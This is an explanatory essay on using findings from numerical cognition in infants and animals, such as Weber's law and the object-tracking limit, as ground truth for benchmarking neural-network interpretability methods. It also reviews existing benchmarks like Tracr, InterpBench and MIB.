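# Numerical cognition as ground truth for testing interpretability methods

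## What is being proposed, and what would count as ground truth?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program built from many simple computing elements, and a training procedure adjusts the connections between them until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the procedure and the training examples, but they do not write the steps that the trained network follows, and nobody can read those steps directly from the millions of adjusted numbers. An interpretability method takes the network's internal activity and returns an explanation of some part of it, such as that certain elements respond to edges or keep a running count.

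It is hard to check whether an explanation is correct, because usually nobody knows the true one. Plausibility is a weak guide, since saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered) and sparse autoencoders (which break activity down into simpler features) both give plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random connections (*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, 2026). Expert judgement is more reliable but still fallible. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated system's explanations with those of human experts on six tasks from the literature, and concluded that the experts' explanations can themselves be subjective or incomplete. Careful reverse engineering can also fall short. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes successive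 attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, a generalised form of arithmetic. One team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

Such disputes lack ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the method under test, against which to score the method's output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for more networks with known explanations, so that researchers can validate their techniques on them.

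One proposal is to test interpretability methods against findings from numerical cognition, the study of how people and other animals perceive and reason about number. Its most basic subject is numerosity, the number of items in a set as perceived without symbols. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* (Zanon, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports that honeybees, guppies, crows and macaques can all learn to pick out particular numerosities, and that newborn humans can tell two sets apart when one holds three times as many items as the other. The field is attractive for interpretability because the task is simple, the experimenter controls the quantity exactly, and researchers have spent decades working out what goes on in subjects who cannot describe it.

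Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) come closest to stating the idea in print, in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied number in small networks because psychologists have examined it in humans of many ages and levels of experience, and because number tasks rest on well-defined variables. Their aim was to understand the networks, whereas the proposal is to test interpretability methods by applying them to a network that handles number and checking their explanations against what the science of number perception has already established. Whether this can work depends on what the science has established, and about which system.

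### Variable, signature and mechanism

When an observer (a child, a monkey or a network) responds correctly to an image of seven black dots on a white background, three things about the episode could serve as ground truth.

The *known variable* is the count. If the experimenter draws seven dots, we know the image contains seven without relying on any theory of perception. But more dots usually also means more ink, greater density or a wider spread, and Zanon and colleagues warn that animals may respond to those quantities instead. Similarly, an interpretability method might identify part of a network as representing number when it actually represents the amount of black in the image. Experimenters can address this by varying the other quantities separately from the count, which is far easier with drawn dots than with food or shoals of fish.

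A *known behavioural signature* is a regular pattern in responses across many images. The best-known one for numerosity is Weber's law, by which the difficulty of telling two numbers apart depends on their ratio. Telling seven dots from eight is about as hard as telling fourteen from sixteen. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* calls this a hallmark of approximate number perception, consistent across cultures, ages and species. The rule is less firm in some tasks. When people estimated the number of dots directly, *Endogenous precision of the number sense* found no evidence that the spread of their estimates grew in proportion to the number.

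A *known mechanism* is the sequence of internal steps that turns the image into the answer "seven". A program could visit each dot in turn and add one, divide the total ink by the size of a dot, or match the picture against stored examples. All three methods give the right answer for this image.

Knowing the variable does not give the signature, because the count in an image determines the right answer but not what a given observer will say. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed seven vision-language models (networks that take images and text together) the same images, each with a recorded count. The share of exactly correct answers ranged from 16 to 84 per cent across the models.

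The signature also does not identify the mechanism, because at least two accounts predict it. Suppose an observer compares two sets whose sizes have the ratio r, larger to smaller. In one account, the internal scale for number is logarithmic, with the same amount of noise everywhere along it. The probability of a correct choice is then Φ(ln r / (√2·w)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and w, the Weber fraction, measures the observer's imprecision. In a rival account, the scale is linear and the noise grows in proportion to the number, which gives Φ((r − 1) / (w·√(r² + 1))). Both expressions depend on the sizes only through their ratio, so both produce the ratio rule. For eight dots against seven, with w at 0.16, each predicts 72 per cent correct.

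That value of w is the median that Park and Starns (2015) measured in their participants in *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*. They separated the two accounts by also looking at response times. Under their model of how decisions build up, noise that grows with number should make people faster and less accurate when the sets get larger but the difference stays the same. People were less accurate but slower, taking 538 milliseconds for 21 dots against 18, compared with 526 for 12 against 9. Park and Starns therefore favour the logarithmic scale. *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, a study of rats making perceptual decisions, considered the same two candidates and could not tell them apart. Richer behavioural data can evidently rule out some mechanisms, but the ratio rule alone is consistent with at least two. Even a logarithmic scale is not a full mechanism, because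 it does not specify how dots on a retina become a position on that scale.

An early example from animal research is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who gave correct answers to sums without doing arithmetic. He tapped out the answers with his hoof, and most scientists at first believed that he could calculate. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* recounts that he kept tapping until he noticed unintentional cues from his experimenter that he had reached the right number.

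*Signatures of a direct sense of number* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing disagreement about how animals perceive number. Some researchers posit a dedicated number sense, while others think the brain derives numerosity from continuous quantities such as area and density. Settling this for monkeys would not settle it for a network, because networks can solve the same task in different ways. Grant and colleagues found such differences among several types of network that they had trained to near-perfect accuracy on one number-matching task. A mechanism found in an animal is therefore a hypothesis about a network, and researchers would have to confirm it in that network before using it to score interpretability methods. Engineers know a network's mechanism outright only when they have deliberately built it in. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic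 explanations have an objective ground truth at all, since one can describe the same computation at several levels of detail.

These differences determine what each kind of ground truth can test. Researchers can use a known count to check a claim that some part of a network carries numerosity. They can use a known signature to check an explanation's predictions about which pairs of numbers the network will confuse, provided the signature has been measured in that network and not only in people. To check a claim about the steps of the computation, they need a known mechanism.

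### The basic tools, on a network of two units

A very small invented network illustrates how interpretability methods arrive at such claims. It takes in an image of dots and outputs a number, with two units, A and B, between input and output. Suppose that after training, A + B equals the number of dots and A − B reflects how large the dots are.

A *unit* is one of the computing elements, roughly like a neuron in a brain. Its *activation* is the value it takes on a given input. For example, unit A might be at 5 and unit B at 2 for seven large dots, while for seven small dots A might be at 3 and B at 4. Neither unit gives the count by itself, since both activations change while the number of dots stays the same.

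A *subspace* is a set of directions in the space of possible activations, usually involving many units. If A and B are the axes of a graph, the direction in which both increase equally is a one-dimensional subspace. The points (5, 2) and (3, 4) have the same position along it because the coordinates of each add up to seven.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from activations. Here it would learn to add A and B and would return seven for both images.

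*Ablation* means removing or neutralising part of the activity to see what depends on it. If the sum averages five over all images, a researcher can reset it to five and leave the difference unchanged, which turns (5, 2) into (4, 1). A network that relies on the sum will then answer "five" for every image.

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the activity on one input with the corresponding part from another. Suppose an image of three dots produces the activity (2, 1) in units A and B, and an image of seven large dots produces (5, 2). The researcher puts the sum from the first image, three, into the run on the second and keeps the second's difference, which gives (3, 0). If the sum carries the count, the network should now answer "three" to a picture of seven dots. Swapping unit A alone would give (2, 2) and the answer "four", which matches neither image. Swapping individual units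 can also fail in trained networks. When Grant and colleagues swapped two units whose activations visibly tracked a count, they got the behaviour they had predicted on only 40 per cent of trials.

A probe tests whether the count can be recovered from A and B together, while the interventions test whether the network uses it. The researcher supplies the correct counts to train the probe, and the procedure doesn't involve the later layers, which turn A and B into an answer. Suppose that in every image used to train the network, a larger number of dots went with smaller dots. The later layers could then have learned to answer well from the difference, A − B. The probe would still read seven from the sum without error, but resetting the sum would not change the network's answers, because the later layers don't use it.

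The same gap exists in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

Interventions test whether a network uses a piece of information, but their results need careful interpretation. If an ablation changes nothing, Barez and colleagues note, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer by another route. If the ablation does change the behaviour, the ablated part matters to that behaviour, but what it does may still be unclear. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Briefly silencing the region disrupts the bird's song at once, yet after permanent damage the bird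 recovers. The immediate disruption occurs because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. An interchange intervention is more informative than an ablation because researchers can predict the particular wrong answer it should produce. But if the network answers "three" as predicted, that shows where it holds the count, not how it obtained it.

### How close published work has come

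As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to score interpretability methods against findings on animals or infants. Existing benchmarks with known answers take those answers from other sources. *Pando* (2026) scores methods on models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses networks, including some with known mechanisms, to show that a standard score can rank the worse of two explanations higher.

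Most work that borrows from the psychology of number has tested what networks can do rather than whether interpretability methods work. *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* (2018) drew on cognitive psychology to test how deep networks handled small and large sets. *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gave vision networks a discrimination task from research on animals and children, and found that even strong networks often failed when, for example, they were trained on solid shapes and tested on unfilled ones. Both papers measured behaviour. Fu and colleagues also added probes to their benchmark, but they say the probing evidence is correlational.

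In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a task from child development in which the subject must judge the proportion of dots of one colour while the count points to the opposite answer. They located one subspace for number and one for proportion in each of twelve vision networks, then removed each subspace in turn and measured how much less accurately a probe read the other quantity. Altering the activations to widen the angle between the two subspaces reduced this loss of accuracy, but barely changed how accurately a probe could read either quantity before any removal. Two networks could therefore have the same probe accuracy but differ considerably in how separately they represent number and proportion.

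The researchers in each of these number studies took their tests and tools as given and used them to learn about networks. A benchmark for interpretability methods would instead run several methods on the same network and compare each explanation with an answer established beforehand. Each of the 10,800 images that Fu and colleagues generated already comes with the correct count. But nobody appears to have used research on animals or infants to write an answer key for the steps between image and count.

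## How are interpretability methods tested now?

The most direct way to know the steps of a network's computation is to write the steps first and then build a network that carries them out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and keeps a list of values for each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately.

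### Networks compiled from a program

One program in *Tracr* computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx" the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then translates the operations one by one, turning those that act on a single position into MLPs and those that combine positions into attention. Finally, it places these blocks in layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, reserves a separate subspace of the residual stream for every variable, and writes out the weights.

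In the finished network, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. The next attention layer averages the marks up to the current position, which gives the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Researchers therefore know the variables, their locations and the order of the steps before they apply any interpretability method.

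The drawback of compiled networks is that they don't resemble trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own direction, whereas trained networks are thought to pack many variables into overlapping directions (superposition). Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, training only the projection between the old dimensions and the new ones. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14.

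Compressing a network that sorts numbers left its answers almost perfect, but the outputs of its layers no longer closely matched the original's (their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.8). The original network used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to have used a single dimension whose value gave the position. A small amount of training had changed how the network encoded a quantity, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, since a method that passes them may still fail elsewhere.

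### Networks trained to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used the ordinary learning procedure to train networks to follow a program. They paired each new transformer with a compiled one and assigned every working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. Suppose the program counts the x's in a sequence and the researchers assign the count to one attention head (one of several that work in parallel in an attention layer). The training then penalises three errors. The first is a wrong answer on an ordinary input. The second is an answer other than "three" when the researchers replace the assigned head's activity on a sequence with five x's with its activity on a sequence with three. The third is an answer other than "five" when they instead replace the activity of a head with no assigned role.

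The last penalty is new. Without it, networks gave the right answers and passed the swaps on their assigned parts, but unassigned parts still affected the output, so the intended circuit (the set of components and connections meant to produce the behaviour) was not the whole mechanism. With the penalty, Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. The full collection has 86 networks, of which 85 follow small programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had proposed for a language task.

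The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, but the networks are tiny and each performs only one task. The answer key specifies which heads and MLPs carry which variables but not how a variable is laid out inside them, so it cannot test a method that looks for subspaces. Gupta and colleagues also found that components outside the circuit affected the output when they set components to zero instead of swapping their activity. They note that the circuits in the key may not be entirely correct, but also that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

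Even so, tests on these networks showed differences between methods that earlier tests had not. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns which components to switch off. The two had performed about equally well when compared against circuits that people had worked out by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on the 16 main networks (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did poorly, but a variant that accumulates gradients over several steps (EAP-IG) did about as well as ACDC.

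Part of this ranking may come from how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until they scored perfectly on the swap tests, and small gradients put methods like EAP at a disadvantage. A network built for testing can favour one family of methods for reasons that don't apply to the networks people want to understand.

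### Ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) moves most of the testing to four pretrained language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks include arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions and indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

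Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so the benchmark relies on faithfulness, a measure of how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it is disrupted. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives the components outside the circuit the activations they would have on an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. Faithfulness is then

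f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 for the fully replaced one and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75.

The benchmark combines f across circuits of nine sizes into two scores. The first increases with f, and the second measures how far f is from 1. If a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, it scores well on the first but worse on the second. The first score suits researchers who want to find the parts that help the model succeed, while the second suits those who want an account of what the model does, including its mistakes.

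A second track tests whether methods can locate a given variable inside the model, and checks the result with interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search, which learns from such interventions which subspace behaves like the variable, performed best in *MIB*. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw units. Researchers know for certain how the model behaves after each intervention, but the variable itself is their hypothesis about how the model does the task.

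*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition using the same benchmark. Four teams entered ten methods, and several improved on the earlier scores, for instance by averaging the results of different circuit-finding methods. Performance could depend heavily on the model. On the names task, one method's circuits were within 0.02 of perfect faithfulness for GPT-2 but 0.57 away for Qwen 2.5, where random circuits were 0.72 away.

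The benchmark also includes one network from *InterpBench* on which methods can be scored against the true circuit, which allows a rough check on faithfulness. In Arad and colleagues' tables, a version of EAP-IG came closer to perfect faithfulness than a simpler version of EAP in ten of eleven combinations of model and task. On the *InterpBench* network, however, the simpler version did better, scoring 0.78 to EAP-IG's 0.71. This is weak evidence, from one small network, that the method with the more faithful circuits isn't always the one that best recovers the mechanism.

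### When the score prefers the wrong circuit

Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness more thoroughly. They used four tasks in pretrained language models, for which earlier researchers had already identified circuits, and ten networks from *InterpBench* with known mechanisms. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit may preserve more behaviour simply by leaving more of the network intact.

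Each circuit's faithfulness was how closely its probabilities for the possible answers matched those of the intact network on 100 validation prompts. Its held-out behaviour was how often it gave the same answer as the intact network on 100 other prompts or, for a task that asks for a year later than a given one, how often its answer was valid. A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness had the worse held-out behaviour.

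One study first edited the reference circuits by swapping some of their components for others from outside. Because this involved no search for circuits, any misranking had to come from the scoring. When the excluded signals were replaced with activity from other prompts, the usual procedure, faithfulness scores misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits on the four language-model tasks. When the signals were replaced with zeros instead, the rate on the year task rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent for the same circuits.

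They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared the circuits each method returned. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that selects connections. The losses are the average difference in held-out behaviour, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs, language models | Average loss | Misranked pairs, known mechanisms | Average loss |
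|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

Most of the losses behind the misranking rates of 13.2 to 24.4 per cent are small. With 100 test prompts, one percentage point is about one prompt, so many misranked pairs contain two circuits of nearly equal quality. Misranking is more serious with other replacements for the missing signals. When zeros were used, faithfulness misranked 42.9 per cent of the Edge-SP pairs from language models, with an average loss of nearly 12 points.

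Geng and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals makes them compute under unfamiliar conditions. A circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked by faithfulness on both sets of prompts and whose held-out behaviour differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recalculated faithfulness. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

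These were selected cases, and the researchers tried up to 50 restorations for each, so the figure of 96 shows that context can cause misranking but doesn't measure how often it does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

The results on networks with known mechanisms matter most for building a benchmark. In one such network, when activations were replaced with zeros, an edited circuit got a higher faithfulness score than the true one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Behaviour on held-out inputs cannot reliably identify the true mechanism either. In another network, the true circuit reproduced 97.8 per cent of the answers, while 30 different circuits found by EAP-IG, at most one of which can be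 the true circuit, averaged 100 per cent.

Knowing the true mechanism is therefore of little use if the score does not show whether a method has found it. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the connections each method selected with those in the true circuit. That comparison requires a description of the true circuit in the same terms as the explanation, and no one has such a description for an ordinary language model.

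### A known machine and a random network

Jonas and Kording ran an older test of the same kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as a behaviour.

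In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn while it ran three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. The remaining few hundred were needed for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although representing brightness was not their function. They concluded that the methods revealed structure in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

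A designed chip differs from a brain or a trained network in many ways, so we can't infer from the study how often such methods fail elsewhere. But it does show that two popular kinds of evidence, what a component responds to and what stops working when it is removed, can each suggest a function the component doesn't have. Research on number in brains and networks relies heavily on both kinds of evidence.

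Another kind of test applies a method to a system that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had another language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, then use each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. They rated a feature as more interpretable when these judgments were more accurate.

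In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each word in a trained model a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. One explanation they consider is that text has a lot of structure, and a random network preserves much of it. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

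The trained and random models did differ on another measure. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they had become more abstract, while features in the random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not evidence that sparse autoencoders have found what a trained model learned, but they do not claim that the autoencoders miss it. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline. Studies of number need the same baseline, because researchers have reported number-selective units in untrained vision networks.

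### What number could add

People chose the mechanisms in compiled networks and in those of *InterpBench*, so a method might do well on them only because it suits mechanisms of that sort. Pretrained language models developed their own mechanisms, but the evidence about those comes from the same kinds of intervention that the benchmark is meant to test. A useful addition would be a network that learned its representation without being explicitly trained to, together with predictions about that representation from an independent source.

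Number might provide both a mechanism that nobody planted and independent evidence about it. Nobody builds a number mechanism into a vision network trained to name the objects in photographs, and psychologists and neuroscientists have based their claims about numerosity on other subjects and other methods. Those claims may be true of monkeys but false of the network, so a benchmark could also include networks with a planted number mechanism, for which the answer is certain.

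Barez and colleagues question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth, and this doubt also applies to all of these tests. Calling a feature a "borzoi detector", or an attention head a "previous-token copier", may reflect the researcher's choices as well as how the network works, and several descriptions can fit the same results. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect one correct description or accept several.

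Even when a network's mechanism was planted, the correct answer depends on how the mechanism is described. Geng and colleagues had to express the known circuits of *InterpBench* as sets of connections, the format their discovery methods produce. For one network, the answer key listed 30 connections, but reproducing the same computation in the new format took 587. A method that returned one list would appear to have missed many connections, or added many, if it were graded against the other. Barez and colleagues still include tasks with ground-truth circuits among the benchmarks they would like to see, and such a benchmark can work if it fixes the level of description in advance. The number of dots in an image is a firmer standard than any account of the steps that lead to it, because it needs no such convention.

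## What do animals and infants do with small and large numbers?

Infants and animals cannot say how many things they see, so researchers infer it from how long the subjects look at a picture, which container they approach or which lever they press. Two patterns recur. Success at telling two large sets apart depends on the ratio between their numbers. Infants can keep track of up to three hidden objects, but when there are more, they seem to lose track of all of them. An answer key based on this research would start from these patterns, so we need to know how reliable they are and what else could produce them.

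### Large numbers and the ratio limit

In a habituation experiment, the experimenter shows an infant pictures with the same number of dots until the infant gets bored and looks for only about half as long as at first, and then changes the number. If the infant looks longer, the infant has noticed a difference. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, tested 16 six-month-olds this way with 8 and 16 dots. Twelve looked longer at the new number, and the average look lasted 6.2 seconds for the new number and 4.7 for the old one. Another 16 infants, tested with 8 and 12 dots, looked about equally long at both.

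Xu and Spelke also controlled the quantities that usually vary with number. During habituation, the dots were larger when there were eight, so every infant saw roughly the same total area of black, about 21 square centimetres. In the test all the dots were the same size, so eight covered about 14 square centimetres and sixteen about 28. An infant who responded only to the area of black would have preferred the same test pictures whichever number she had seen before, but the infants' preference depended on the earlier number. Density could not explain the result either, since all the test pictures had the same density, halfway between the two used in habituation.

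Lipton and Spelke (2003), in *Origins of Number Sense*, found the same limit in six-month-olds who heard sequences of sounds. The infants could tell apart numbers in a ratio of 2:1 but not 3:2. Precision improves with age. Infants manage 3:2 by about nine months, and Barner's (2025) encyclopedia article *Numerical Cognition* puts the limit at about 8:7 by high school.

Newborns are less precise. *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (Izard, Sann and colleagues, 2009) tested infants who were on average 49 hours old. Each infant heard syllables in groups of a fixed size, such as "tu-tu-tu-tu", for two minutes, then saw pictures of colourful shapes while the sounds continued. When the numbers were 4 and 12, 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the picture that matched the sounds in number, and the result was the same for 6 and 18. For 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 did, which is not a statistically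 significant preference.

These thresholds depend on the task as well as on age. Wang and Feigenson (2020) tested 128 four-month-olds with a habituation task like the one used with older infants, and found that they needed a fourfold change. Newborns responded to a threefold difference, but the tasks explain this more plausibly than a decline in ability does, since newborns had to match pictures to ongoing sounds and the four-month-olds had to notice a change between pictures. Looking times also cannot show that an infant is unable to tell two numbers apart, because she may notice the difference and not find it interesting.

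Researchers can train animals over many trials to respond by making choices. In experiments that Izard and colleagues review, rats learned to press one lever after a short sequence of sounds and another after a longer one, then responded correctly to sequences that mixed sounds and touches. Monkeys trained to match 2, 3, 5 and 8 items across sight and sound could afterwards match every number up to 9. But the monkeys needed thousands of trials, and the rats may have learned only "less" and "more". Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, review evidence that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and invertebrates can discriminate between numbers. They treat the ratio effect as the main signature of the approximate number system, a proposed system for estimating numerosity whose error grows in proportion to the number.

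### Weber's law as a formula

The standard model of these comparisons is one of the two accounts that Park and Starns compared, the one with a linear scale and noise that grows in proportion to the number. Seeing n items produces an internal value with a mean of n and a standard deviation of w × n, where w is the Weber fraction, and the observer picks the set with the higher value. The difference between the two values has a mean of n₁ − n₂ and a standard deviation of w√(n₁² + n₂²), so the probability of a correct choice is

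P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10 against 12 with w = 0.15, the difference is 2 and the denominator is 0.15 × 15.62, or 2.34. That gives Φ(0.85), which is about 80 per cent. For 20 against 24 the difference and the denominator both double, so the result is the same.

| Comparison (w = 0.15) | Difference | Ratio | Predicted correct |
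|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 7 | 2 | 1.40 | 94% |
| 10 against 12 | 2 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 20 against 22 | 2 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 20 against 24 | 4 | 1.20 | 80% |
| 10 against 15 | 5 | 1.50 | 97% |

Two other well-known effects follow from the formula. The *distance effect* is that numbers are easier to tell apart when they differ more. For example, accuracy rises from 80 to 97 per cent when the comparison changes from 10 against 12 to 10 against 15. The *size effect* is that the same difference is harder to notice between larger numbers. In the top three rows, accuracy falls from 94 to 80 to 67 per cent, although the difference is always two. Any system whose accuracy depends only on the ratio and rises with it will show ratio, distance and size effects, so finding all three in the same data does not provide three independent pieces of evidence for a mechanism.

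### Small numbers and the item limit

The approximate number system has no upper limit and should work best on small sets, but the experiments in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More* (Feigenson, Carey and Hauser, 2002) contradict this prediction. An experimenter placed crackers one at a time into two opaque containers while an infant aged 10 or 12 months watched, then let the infant crawl to either container. Each infant had only one trial, so none could learn the answer through practice.

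| Crackers | Infants choosing the larger number |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 26 of 32 |
| 2 against 3 | 26 of 32 |
| 3 against 4 | 13 of 28 |
| 2 against 4 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 against 6 | 6 of 16 |

A ratio limit cannot explain these results. Infants chose at random between two and four crackers, yet they succeeded at one against two, which has the same ratio, and at two against three, which has a harder one. With w set to about 0.31, the formula matches the observed 81 per cent at two against three and predicts 92 per cent at two against four and at three against six. Infants also fell short of 92 per cent at one against two, so some were probably not paying attention. But inattention would not reduce performance to chance only when a container held more than three crackers.

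An item limit fits better, with infants keeping a separate mental record of each cracker, called an object file, and holding at most three in a set. The limit seems to apply to each container separately, because infants succeeded at two against three, which required remembering five crackers in all. Feigenson and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Thirteen of 16 infants chose six crackers over three when the crackers stayed in view, so they did want more than three. Infants also chose two crackers over one when the experimenter moved each cracker in and out of the container, which made the sequence as long and complex as the one for two against four.

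Rhesus monkeys showed a similar pattern with apple slices in earlier work by two of the same researchers. They succeeded at one against two, two against three and three against four, but failed at four against eight and even at three against eight. *"Catastrophic" set size limits on infants' capacity to represent objects* (Wang and Kibbe, 2024) describes later experiments in which infants chose at random between one cracker and four, but succeeded with four crackers against none. They seemed to remember that the container held something, but not how much.

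Researchers have also tested memory for hidden objects by letting infants reach into a box. Infants who saw three objects go in and got back only some of them kept searching for the rest. When four went in and infants got two back, they searched no longer than when the box was empty.

### One system or two?

Many psychologists explain the contrast with two systems. The approximate number system estimates the size of large sets, and an object tracking system follows up to three or four individual items. The object tracking system holds number only implicitly, because it has one record per object and no separate value for the total. Wang and Kibbe cite a habituation study in which six-month-olds failed to tell two objects from four but could tell four from eight, which fits this division especially well. Adults also seem to change method at around four items. They identify the number of items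 in smaller sets quickly and almost without error, an ability called subitizing, but make increasingly large errors beyond that.

The adult evidence is less conclusive than it looks. Lorenzi and colleagues mention the view that there is only an approximate system, whose noise is too small to notice when sets are small. The standard model makes this plausible for comparisons, since with w at 0.15 it predicts 97 per cent correct for two against three. The view is less plausible when people have to name the number. An internal value for three would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and rounding it to the nearest whole number would give the right answer only 73 per cent of the time, falling to 60 per cent for four. Adults who see the items clearly do much better.

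Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020) proposed a single system that avoids this problem. They assumed that how often people need to represent a number falls with its square, so that seven comes up 1/49 as often as one. Rarer numbers take more information to specify exactly. Under this assumption, one requires about 0.7 bits, three 3.9, four 4.7 and eight 6.7. They then calculated which noisy representation would have the smallest average squared error if an observer could process only a limited number of bits. With a limit of about four bits, the best representation is almost exact for the smallest numbers and approximate for larger ones, with errors that grow in proportion to the number. The discontinuity arises without a second system because only the small numbers fit within the limit.

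The theory also predicts that the exact range shrinks when people have less time. In four preregistered experiments with 100 participants each, Cheyette and Piantadosi flashed between 1 and 15 dots and varied either how long the dots stayed on the screen, from 40 to 640 milliseconds, or how clearly they stood out. With very short exposures, people made errors even on small numbers. The first experiment gave an estimated capacity of 4.2 bits, which corresponds to an exact range of about four. The theory fitted the data much better than a model in which noise was proportional to the number for small and large numbers alike.

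Infants' behavior is harder to explain with this theory. Cheyette and Piantadosi suggest that infants have less memory capacity and therefore represent even small numbers approximately. If so, infants should still find it easier to compare one with four than two with three, because the ratio is much larger. Wang and Kibbe point out that if infants used a single system, they should keep at least a rough idea of how many objects are hidden, but the cracker experiments suggest that they do not.

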